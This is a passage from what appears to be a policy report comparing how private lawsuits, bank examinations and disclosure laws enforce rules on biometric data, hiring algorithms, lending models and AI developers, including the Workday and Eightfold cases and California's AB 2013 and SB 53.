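Workers have five years to sue, so the total could be five times as much. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for about 9,500 workers. The court's majority responded that judges could award less and invited the legislature to clarify the law.

No court has made a company pay anything like $17 billion. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per worker before legal fees. The railway BNSF lost the first case to reach a jury, which was over truck drivers' fingerprints, and faced damages of $228 million. The judge ordered a new trial on the amount, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

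In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. It also confirmed that an electronic signature counts as a written release. The employer in the example would again owe $200,000. Courts have disagreed about whether the limit applies to suits filed before the change. New filings appear to have slowed since the amendment, but $1,000 per person is still a large sum for a company with thousands of workers or millions of users.

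### Deleted faceprints and products missing from Illinois

Facebook paid $650 million to settle a suit over software that recognised faces in users' photographs. About 1.6 million people in Illinois filed claims and received at least $345 each. A judge approved the settlement in 2021, and that November Facebook shut the system down and deleted the face data of more than a billion people worldwide. It cited public concern and unclear regulation, so the Illinois suit was probably one of several pressures.

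The link between the lawsuit and the change is clearer for Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from photographs it collected online. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, it agreed to stop giving most private companies across the United States access to its database.

Other companies kept products out of Illinois. Google blocked a feature there that matched selfies to faces in paintings, and Sony did not sell its robot dog there because it recognises its owners' faces. Both companies could have offered these products legally by obtaining consent, so residents lost the chance to decide for themselves whether to use them.

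These companies were all large enough to make the news, so their decisions are weak evidence of how many ordinary employers began collecting signatures. Still, a form costs so little that any employer who has heard of the act has good reason to use one.

Texas has a similar biometric law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the state attorney general can enforce it. The current version dates from 2009, and Texas brought its first case in 2022, against Facebook's parent company, Meta. The state won $1.4 billion, more than twice the Illinois settlement, but small employers had little reason to fear a law that had produced no cases for 13 years. The states differ in size and politics, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the main advantage of private suits is how often people bring them.

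### Polluters that publish the evidence

The US Clean Water Act has let citizens sue polluters since 1972. Large plants must file monthly reports on their own discharges, which makes these suits unusually easy to prove. If a plant's permit allows 30 milligrams of a pollutant per litre and its June report gives 45, the plaintiff can prove the violation with those two public documents. The plaintiff does not have to show that the plant was careless, and courts have been reluctant to accept the defence that a company's own measurements were wrong. The two sides therefore often argue mainly about the penalty.

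Plaintiffs must give the plant and the government 60 days' notice before suing. They cannot sue if the government is already pursuing the violation diligently in court, or if the violation has ended and is unlikely to recur. Penalties can exceed $60,000 a day, but they go to the US Treasury. Plaintiffs can recover only their legal costs, so they have less reason than in Illinois to sue over a trivial breach.

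Someone suing over a missing bias audit would start with far less evidence, because the employer holds the information that shows whether the law covers its software. She can demand that information in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant material, but a judge can dismiss her complaint before then if it contains too few facts.

A right to sue would therefore be more effective if employers also had to file regular reports listing their hiring tools, the jobs they used them for and the share of applicants they selected from each group. Lying in these reports would need a separate penalty, as it has in water law.

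Applicants can sometimes produce evidence themselves. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) examines 15 American cases. One concerned iTutor, a tutoring company whose software allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The case began when an applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. This method exposes a fixed age limit, but it would rarely reveal software that marks older people down slightly. The paper lists limited access to information and missing data on race and sex among the main obstacles in algorithmic discrimination cases.

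### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used hiring software from Workday. Every one rejected him, sometimes within hours, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. He sued Workday in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin rejected his claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let him argue disparate impact, which requires no proof of intent.

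Federal employment law mainly covers employers, and Workday had neither employed Mobley nor turned him down. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that he argued Workday was liable as the employers' agent. Lin allowed the claims to proceed in July 2024. If this theory survives, a single suit can challenge a tool that hundreds of employers use, whereas New York City's hiring-audit law applies only to the employers.

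In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over can join by opting in. Workday had told the court that its system handled about 1.1 billion rejected applications in the period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. Lin reasoned that the applicants share the question of whether the software disadvantages older people, even if employers give its recommendations different weight.

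Three weeks before that ruling, President Trump had ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley's theory in 2024. His suit continued without the agency because the order did not bind private plaintiffs.

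Lin widened the case in June 2026 by letting claims under California law proceed. Applicants in other states may also be able to rely on that law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Lin struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools to hire its own staff.

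Workday also argues that the federal age discrimination law lets only employees, not job applicants, sue for disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have agreed with that reading, but Lin ruled that applicants can sue. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. A higher court could still overturn her ruling after the case ends.

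Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

### What discovery has produced

Mobley's side caused some of the delay. Lin wrote in the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that evidence strongly suggested Mobley's lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any of them, and they seemed to have left whole volumes of documents unopened for months. Lin questioned whether they could adequately represent a class that might include hundreds of millions of people. Private enforcement needs no public budget, but it still depends on someone funding the work and doing it well.

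The plaintiffs then failed to get Workday's own bias tests, one of the two kinds of evidence they most needed. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a ruling of 29 May 2026 that let Workday withhold the tests. Attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected them because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data, the tests served to inform legal advice, and Workday had not given the results to a regulator. The judge ruled that Workday did not waive the privilege by publishing a fact sheet that mentioned its bias testing.

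The same ruling kept the plaintiffs from getting applicants' records from Workday, because its contracts make those records the employers' property (CDF Labor Law, 2026). By then, some of the employers the plaintiffs had subpoenaed were telling them to ask Workday. The judge encouraged the plaintiffs, Workday and the employers to resolve the problem together.

The plaintiffs won access to reports on the make-up of Workday's workforce because Workday uses the same tools on its own applicants. They also obtained testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers.

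The plaintiffs asked Lin in September to certify nationwide classes. Workday opposed this in November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says the case concerns three different features, built by two companies, that each employer can switch on or off. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the vast majority of the 15,000. It counts 112 employers in the plaintiffs' statements that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not.

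If that count is right, fewer than one in five of those employers used the AI features. Many people who blame an algorithm may then be wrong about their own case, but they have no way to check.

Workday adds that people reported the same rejections and silence from both sets of employers. This is weak evidence that the software is fair, because with about 13 applications for every offer, most people will get rejections whatever tool an employer uses. A useful comparison would need selection rates by age, which the plaintiffs' expert could not calculate because the discovery data did not include ages. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

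### Eightfold and the undisclosed score

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI in a California state court in January 2026, alleging that the company scored them without telling them. This claim does not require them to prove that its software is biased.

Eightfold combines applicants' résumés with public professional information, employers' data and its own data sets to give each applicant a "match score" for a job, according to TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026). Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) says the company also allegedly labels people with terms like "introvert" before a human reads their applications.

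The plaintiffs rely mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which regulates companies that compile reports on people for decisions about credit, housing or work. Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* also brings claims under two California laws. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) frames the question as whether the score is a "consumer report". If it is, an employer needs an applicant's permission to obtain it and must give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. She can then dispute mistakes. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) notes that the company selling the report must also get employers to certify that they follow these rules.

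National Law Review reports that damages are $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation and that Eightfold's database holds a billion profiles. Even a class of one million people could claim at least $100 million.

Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data that candidates chose to share or its customers supplied. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the act does not apply to software that employers use internally to analyse such data, as MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports.

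Whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to a hiring algorithm may depend largely on where the data comes from. A program that only sorts the résumés an employer has already received is hard to describe as a credit bureau, but a company that adds facts from elsewhere and sells the result looks much more like one. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that supervises consumer lending, said the act could cover algorithmic scores that employers buy, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025.

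The case has since moved to federal court. As of early December 2026, no ruling on the motion to dismiss appears to have been reported, and discovery does not seem to have produced public evidence about how Eightfold builds its scores. A win for the plaintiffs could also help people in Mobley's position, because applicants who received their scores would at least know that software had ranked them.

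### Standing and arbitration

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete harm. Showing that a company broke a law is not always enough, even if Congress has created a right to sue over the violation. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged the 8,185 class members as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only the 1,853 members whose reports had gone to outside businesses could recover damages over those reports. It found that the others had not suffered a concrete harm because nobody else had seen the false label.

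Kistler and Bhaumik have a stronger argument for standing if employers received their scores, though they may have to show this for everyone in their class. Losing on standing would not necessarily end the case. State courts set their own rules on standing, as Illinois did in *Rosenbach*, and a federal judge who finds no standing in a case that began in state court normally sends it back.

Water pollution plaintiffs can usually establish standing more easily. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court held that people had standing because they had stopped fishing and swimming in a river they reasonably feared was polluted, although the trial judge had found no proven harm to the river.

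Arbitration clauses are a barrier even for people with a clear injury. These contract terms send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, usually one person at a time. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2018 that employers can use them to stop workers from suing as a group. Few lawyers will take a single $1,000 claim, so these clauses can make the right to sue almost useless. Applicants have no employment contract yet, but they may accept similar terms when they create an account on a job site.

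Lawyers have responded to arbitration clauses by filing thousands of claims at once, since companies often have to pay a fee for each. About 50,000 people filed claims against Samsung over face recognition in its photo app. Samsung refused to pay its share of the fees, about $4 million, and in 2024 a federal appeals court overturned an order requiring it to pay. Arbitration is also usually confidential, so a successful claim does little to warn other companies.

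### Technical claims and private tests

Business groups object that the Illinois biometric law lets people who lost nothing collect money. Many of the workers who sued knew that the time clock scanned their fingers, and nobody had misused the data. Lawyers for the class also take a large share of many settlements. The objection is reasonable, particularly when damages multiply with every scan. But complying costs little, and employers had little reason to take the law seriously until people could win money for violations. Limiting damages to one payment per person, as Illinois did, addresses much of the objection while still allowing people to sue.

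Private suits can also change a product. Tenants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, whose software scored rental applicants, alleging that the scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic people with housing vouchers. In the settlement, SafeRent agreed to stop supplying its scores for applicants who use vouchers.

Like complaints, private suits leave out people who never learn that software scored them. Mobley at least knew he had applied through Workday. The 15,000 people in the age collective are a tiny fraction of those who might be eligible.

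The threat of a lawsuit can make companies less open about their own tests. After the May ruling, Maatman and colleagues advised companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays privileged. A company can use a private test to fix its software, but applicants and employers choosing between products won't see it. Some New York employers have already withheld bias audits they paid for.

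Connecticut has tried to give companies a reason to disclose their anti-bias tests. Cunningham and Witt report that under a new state law, courts may consider evidence of such testing when they judge a discrimination claim. The law's main provisions on hiring software start in October 2027. Companies with good results will probably disclose them, but those with bad results can still rely on their lawyers to keep them confidential.

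### Illinois and Colorado in 2026

Illinois also regulates AI in employment through its general civil rights law. Since January 2026, the law has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for one. Failing to tell employees that AI is involved is itself a civil rights violation. A worker first files a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights and can later go to court.

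The new rules do not offer the fixed $1,000 that made the biometric law so attractive to lawyers. A worker must show an actual loss, which may be close to zero when the violation is a missing notice. Discrimination claims are worth more but are harder to prove. The department has drafted detailed rules on what the notice must contain, but Cunningham and Witt report that the department had postponed them as of June, so employers must give notice without final instructions on how.

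Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems, including hiring software, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Only the state attorney general could have enforced it. The legislature postponed the law until 30 June 2026, and in April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing among other things that it unconstitutionally compelled speech. The US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side.

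Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* reports that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to pause the case because the legislature might soon change the law. On 27 April the judge agreed and suspended enforcement. Colorado then repealed the law before it took effect and replaced it with SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027.

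The attorney general was the law's only enforcer, so an order against that one office suspended the law statewide. A similar order against the Illinois attorney general would not by itself stop a rejected applicant from filing a discrimination claim.

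## Bank examiners and the testing of lending models for discrimination

Government examiners regularly visit American banks even if no customer has complained, whereas outsiders usually examine hiring software only after a rejected applicant complains or sues. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and two years later Congress added race, age, religion and other characteristics. Lenders have used scoring formulas for most of the time since. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) points out that lenders' compliance programmes are probably the longest-running tests of algorithms for discrimination.

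Examiners traditionally looked for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on race or another protected characteristic, or on a deliberate stand-in for it. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disadvantages a group, unless the rule serves a legitimate business need that a less discriminatory rule could not meet.

### How an examination runs

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines national banks, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examine state-chartered banks. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) covers the largest banks and some nonbank lenders.

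Examiners first decide where to look for discrimination. Under the FDIC's *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, which several regulators share, they build an overview of the bank, check its compliance programme for weaknesses and review its home loans. They are likely to examine a bank more closely if it lets loan officers waive its rules.

The bank has to give examiners its policies and loan files. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to keep consumer applications for 25 months, so examiners can study rejected applicants as well as customers.

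Examiners can compare individual files. If a bank rejected a Black applicant whose debt payments took 41% of her income but approved a similar white applicant at 44%, the examiner will ask why. *Anatomy of a Fair-lending Exam*, a paper on the use of statistics in these examinations, notes that a single pair proves little because such differences can be random. The OCC has therefore used regression analysis in selected examinations to test whether race, national origin or sex affected decisions across many files.

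An invented example shows the idea. A bank rejects 31% of Black applicants and 16% of white applicants. Among white applicants, it rejects 10% of those with high credit scores and 40% of those with low scores. Half the Black applicants have low scores, compared with a fifth of the white applicants. If the bank treated both groups alike at each score level, it would reject this share of Black applicants:

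(0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 40%) = 25%

Credit scores account for nine points of the 15-point gap, and the examiner will want an explanation for the other six. Regression makes this adjustment for many factors at once. The bank could also be liable for disparate impact over the nine points, even though it applied its formula consistently, if another formula predicted defaults just as well with a smaller gap.

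The law firm Hudson Cook describes a CFPB review of car lenders' scoring models, some of which had more than 1,000 inputs. Examiners warned that some inputs might act as proxies for protected characteristics. They also found that lenders had not checked whether they were giving rejected applicants accurate reasons for the decision.

The regulator gives the bank its findings privately and can direct it to fix the problem. If the bank does not, the regulator can begin formal enforcement. As the CFPB describes in the Federal Register (2024), regulators must refer a lender to the Justice Department when they have reason to believe that it has engaged in a pattern or practice of lending discrimination. Ncontracts' *Fair Lending DOJ Referrals Up 175%* (2024) reports that in 2023 regulators cited 189 institutions for violations and made 33 referrals, up from 12 in 2020. Most of the cited institutions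 therefore dealt only with their regulator.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

Mortgage lenders have to ask applicants about their race and ethnicity, though applicants may decline to answer. Other lenders generally may not ask. Regulation B makes an exception for lenders that want the information to test themselves, but few use it. Most instead estimate race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

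The method starts with the racial mix of people who share the applicant's surname, then adjusts it for where the applicant lives. For each group, the lender multiplies the share of people with that surname who belong to the group by the share of the whole group that lives in the applicant's neighbourhood. It then scales the results so they add up to 100%.

Suppose 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are white, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to three in every 100,000 Black Americans and one in every 100,000 white Americans. The chance that she is Black is:

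(0.4 × 3) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 67%

When a lender calculates approval rates, it can count an applicant with an estimated two-thirds chance of being Black as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a white one. This can make a large gap look small. For example, a lender might approve 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, with approval depending only on race. Half its applicants have an estimated 80% chance of being Black, the other half have a 20% chance, and both estimates are right on average. The weighted approval rates are then 73.6% for white applicants and 66.4% for Black applicants, a gap of about seven points instead of 20. With other patterns of approval, the method can exaggerate a gap.

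The CFPB reassured lenders that they could use the method by publishing a paper on it. Black and colleagues found that this made testing for racial discrimination common, but also gave lenders a reason not to collect accurate data. Lenders still have no established way to estimate most other characteristics, such as disability.

### What lenders test

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people for up to an hour each: 11 engineers, ten people from vendors and other outside organisations, seven lawyers and seven current or former regulators. They had approached more than 100 people, largely through professional contacts and referrals. No interviewee came from a smaller lender or a state regulator, so the findings probably describe the better-staffed programmes.

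Everyone interviewed from a lender covered by the law described a team responsible for fair lending. Lenders typically rank their models by risk and give the most scrutiny to models that approve or price loans. Staff check each input for links to protected characteristics. A former regulator said firms often sort inputs into red, yellow and green lists, banning the red inputs and requiring more analysis of the yellow ones.

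For the riskiest models, lenders also compare results across groups, often using a measure similar to the impact ratio in New York's hiring audits. Regulators have never said which measure to use or how big a gap is too big, and practice varies widely. One lender treats a model as low risk if its predictions do not widen the historical differences in default rates between groups. Another often skips statistical tests for conventional models because it is confident it could justify the models.

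When a test finds a gap, many lenders search for a less discriminatory model that performs about as well. Most remove one input, retrain the model, check the gap and try the next. This is a weak method for complex models, because other inputs can carry the same information. Removing an applicant's postcode changes little if the model also uses data on where she shops. A few lenders instead build thousands of versions and choose the fairest one that performs within 1–2% of the best.

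Whether a lender adopts a fairer model depends largely on how much performance it will give up. One interviewee described modellers who would reject a fairer version of a model for scoring 0.49 instead of 0.50 on a measure of how well it separates defaulters from other borrowers. The same interviewee complained that lenders let models lose 2.5% or even 5% of their performance with age before retraining them. The fair lending team can object, but business executives make the final decision and can choose to accept the legal risk.

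Many lenders keep data on race away from the people who build the models because they fear that using it would count as disparate treatment. Some engineers are told to change a model without seeing the test it failed, so they have to guess at a solution.

### Why lenders do it

Interviewees said lenders did specific fair lending work mainly because of examinations, and less because of private lawsuits, although borrowers can sue under the same laws. A lender's lawyer said the firm searched for alternatives and documented the search more to avoid "an unpleasant fair lending exam" than out of concern about litigation. An interviewee who knew the insurance industry had seen no regular testing there and thought insurers would not test unless someone made them.

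The interviews are good evidence of what compliance staff worry about, but weaker evidence that examinations make lending fairer. The study did not measure lenders' results, and people whose jobs depend on examinations may overrate their value. Lenders can also prepare for an examiner by writing better justifications. One interviewee said that many institutions want "a credible performance" of a search for a better model. Examiners can at least ask to see a lender's tests and the alternatives it rejected, whereas nobody can do this when a New York employer withholds its bias audit.

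### The federal retreat

The April 2025 executive order that took federal agencies out of disparate impact cases over hiring also applied to lending. The CFPB dropped the parts of its open examinations and investigations that relied on disparate impact and terminated orders based on it, according to its *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 2024*. The *Semi-Annual Report, October 2024*, which covers events through December 2025, adds that the agency closed 76% of its supervisory actions of all kinds, nearly 1,500 in total, and most of its open examinations.

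The CFPB's *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans and Fighting Debanking* sets out the agency's new priorities, which are intentional discrimination with identified victims and banks that refuse customers because of their politics or religion. Few algorithmic cases will fit the first priority, because a model with 1,000 inputs can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, and the people it rejects rarely know why.

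Ncontracts reports that the FDIC has also dropped disparate impact from its examinations and now examines well-rated banks with assets under $350 million about once every six years. Lenders must keep applications for only 25 months, so such a bank could lawfully discard most of the files before examiners return. The credit union regulator has also moved away from disparate impact, but Federal Reserve examiners were still looking for unequal pricing and neglected neighbourhoods in December 2025, according to Cooley's *Key Fair Lending Updates From the Fed's 2025 Interagency Webinar*. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact in August 2026, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

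In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to write the change into Regulation B. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the proposal drew about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The CFPB finalised the rule largely unchanged on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. It removes disparate-impact liability, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts lending programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups.

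The CFPB argues that the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not support disparate impact claims. It also fears that such claims push lenders to balance their results by race. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights group, and three other organisations sued in May. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), NFHA objects that regulators had read the act as supporting these claims for fifty years and that the CFPB gave no example of racial balancing. Two more groups filed a second suit in Massachusetts in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

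### Whether lenders still test

Nobody appears to have measured whether lenders have tested less since the retreat began. Black and colleagues finished their interviews before the new rule, so their study does not cover what lenders did after it. The most direct evidence comes from BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that help lenders test for discrimination and joined the NFHA's lawsuit. They say lenders have cut back on this work or stopped asking for it. Both firms would gain if the court struck down the rule, and some lenders may have moved the testing in-house.

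Lenders still have legal reasons to test their models for discrimination. A lawyers' briefing on Mondaq advises them not to abandon disparate impact analysis, because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still allow such claims. Borrowers also have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and courts will decide for themselves what the act means. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields (Smith 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has its own disparate impact rules, though mortgage lenders are suing to block them (Lee 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*).

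But if the interviewees were right that examinations matter more than lawsuits, testing will probably decline. The NFHA also cites comments from two business groups as a sign that lenders may give up voluntary testing, because they now fear that the CFPB would treat any correction as intentional discrimination. The search for fairer models seems most at risk, because it uses estimates of race to choose between models. Checks for proxies are safer, since the new rule still bars neutral criteria that a lender deliberately uses as stand-ins for race.

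Because the agencies have retreated unevenly, researchers could measure the effect by comparing smaller banks under the Federal Reserve with similar ones under the FDIC, before and after the FDIC changed its examinations. Public mortgage data, which the CFPB still released for 2025, would show whether approval gaps widened. Researchers would have to ask the banks whether they had stopped testing their lending models for discrimination.

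### What the public cannot see

Because examinations are confidential, a bank can more easily be frank with an examiner about a bad test result, without revealing it to plaintiffs or the press. Federal law also lets banks give regulators privileged documents without losing the privilege, so an examiner can read the kind of bias test that Workday kept from the people suing it.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from judging either the banks or the examiners. Black and colleagues warn that it can also lock in weak methods that the industry prefers, and the continued use of one-input-at-a-time searches may be an example. When the CFPB closed nearly 1,500 supervisory actions, the public could not tell how many concerned lending models or whether the lenders had already fixed the problems.

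New York's hiring-audit law has the opposite weakness. Employers had to publish their audits, which let researchers find impossible ratios and missing dates in them, but employers with bad results could avoid scrutiny by publishing nothing. A regulator could combine the two approaches by examining the full tests in private and publishing a short summary for each company. The inspectors of American audit firms similarly publish some findings and keep others private unless the firm fails to fix the problem within a year.

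### Why banks are easier to inspect

A bank needs a licence to operate, so its regulator knows that it exists and has power over it. Regulators can delay a merger or a new branch because of a poor compliance record, which may worry executives more than a fine. No city agency has that power over an ordinary employer that buys hiring software.

Banking regulators employ a permanent staff of examiners who already visit banks for many other reasons. Checking lending models adds to their work, whereas an agency that wanted to examine hiring tools would have to create an examination program.

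The third advantage is data. Since 1975, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act has made many lenders report on their home loans, and the reports now include each applicant's race, sex and income and the lender's decision. Examiners can look for suspicious gaps between groups before they visit a lender, and journalists and plaintiffs can look for them too. Car loans and credit cards have no equivalent public record, so outsiders depend much more on the examiners for those products.

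Even in finance, oversight has gaps. Fair lending law covers lenders but not the vendors that sell them credit scores, according to Black and colleagues. Examiners also have wide discretion over what to look for, so a new administration can quickly end a line of inquiry. The CFPB, for example, effectively ended its disparate impact reviews with an internal memo, before the president's order and a year before it changed the rule.

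## Disclosure laws for AI developers and online platforms

American bank examiners can ask to see a lender's files and tests. Governments usually know less about AI developers and online platforms, and they have relied heavily on documents the companies write about themselves. California's AB 2013 requires makers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act covers online platforms such as X and TikTok, and the AI Act covers general-purpose models.

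| Law | Who can demand evidence | Who can punish | Maximum penalty | Record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | State attorney general, by subpoena | Attorney general and some local prosecutors | $2,500 per violation | No reported penalty |
| SB 53 | State attorney general, by subpoena | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | A watchdog alleges breaches; no reported penalty |
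| RAISE Act | State attorney general, by subpoena | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts in January 2027 |
| Digital Services Act | European Commission, outside auditors, approved researchers | European Commission | 6% of worldwide yearly revenue | Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 |
| AI Act (general-purpose models) | European Commission | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Powers began in August 2026; no reported fine |

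### California's training-data summaries

AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to state where their training data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. The bill originally required "a description" of the data. Shen and colleagues trace how legislators cut this to "a high-level summary" after industry objections and let developers give the number of data points as a general range.

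OpenAI posted a short document listing broad sources, such as public data, data from partners and material from users. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services and acknowledged that its data may include copyrighted works. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every item on the law's list. Shen and colleagues found that none of the three disclosures was specific enough to protect copyright or personal data. An author who wants to know whether a company trained on her book would need to search the training data or have someone search it for her, and the law does not provide for that.

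California set no standard format, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a vague summary breaks the law. A template alone may not help much. *Disclosure or Marketing* (2026), by Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, examined 39 fact sheets in which AI vendors answered the same 23 open-ended questions for American local governments. Vendors often treated the sheets as marketing, and many answers lacked the detail on design and testing that officials needed. The coalition of governments that collected the sheets checked them mainly for completeness, not accuracy. A legal duty might produce better disclosures than these voluntary ones, but only if an official rejects bad answers.

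Nobody appears to have published a broad count of compliance with AB 2013. Such a count would be much easier to make than a count of New York City's bias audits, because AB 2013 covers nearly every generative AI system offered to Californians. If a popular chatbot lacks the required summary, an official can usually assume that its developer has broken the law.

The law does not say who should make that check. The $2,500 cap comes from California's Unfair Competition Law, which the attorney general can enforce. Shen and colleagues note that private plaintiffs can also sue under it, but only if the developer's failure to disclose cost them money. An author whose loss comes from the training itself may not qualify. A plaintiff who wins can get only a court order or restitution, so she has more reason to sue for copyright infringement.

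Penalties capped at $2,500 per violation can still add up to a large sum, depending on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, under this law and a similar one on advertising. The trial judge had counted each misleading communication as a violation. A missing web page is harder to divide into many violations, and no court has decided whether it would count as one violation, one per model or one per day.

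Copyright gives developers a strong reason to stay vague. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works. If a frank summary raised the chance of a case that size by just one in a thousand, its expected cost would be:

$1.5 billion × 0.001 = $1.5 million

That is 600 times the maximum penalty for a single violation. A developer is probably safest publishing a vague summary, which gives copyright owners little useful information and is hard for prosecutors to challenge.

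Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013. It argues that the law destroys its trade secrets and unconstitutionally forces it to speak, and that competitors would learn more from the summaries than consumers would. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI's point about consumers is its best one, since a buyer can do little with a statement that a chatbot learned from "publicly available data". But such statements are this vague partly because of amendments that the industry asked for.

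### Safety plans that developers write themselves

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which only a few companies can afford. Its strictest requirements are for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that developers must publish a transparency report before they release or modify a model. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public.

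Under SB 53, each company writes its own rules and must follow them, so the state does not have to decide what a safe model is. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this approach in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). A company could lawfully promise to do almost nothing, and it can drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new version of its framework. However, it must publish a justification for any material change, so customers and journalists can at least see what it dropped.

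Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend the approach as a way to learn before writing stricter rules. AI changes quickly, developers have most of the expertise, and a government that sets detailed standards now may lock in bad ones. This is reasonable for a first law, but it depends on the state being able to check what companies tell it. Singer and colleagues say California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. ARI expects that, without outside verification, the state will enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

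In 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which required companies to have reasonable safety protocols. A court could have judged whether a company's protocols were reasonable. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar measures in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. According to ARI, legislators in Illinois and Michigan have proposed adding third-party audits.

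### Missing risk tiers at OpenAI

OpenAI published its framework for SB 53 in May 2026. It committed to assessing each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The model would get a risk tier from one to three in each category, with higher tiers requiring stronger safeguards.

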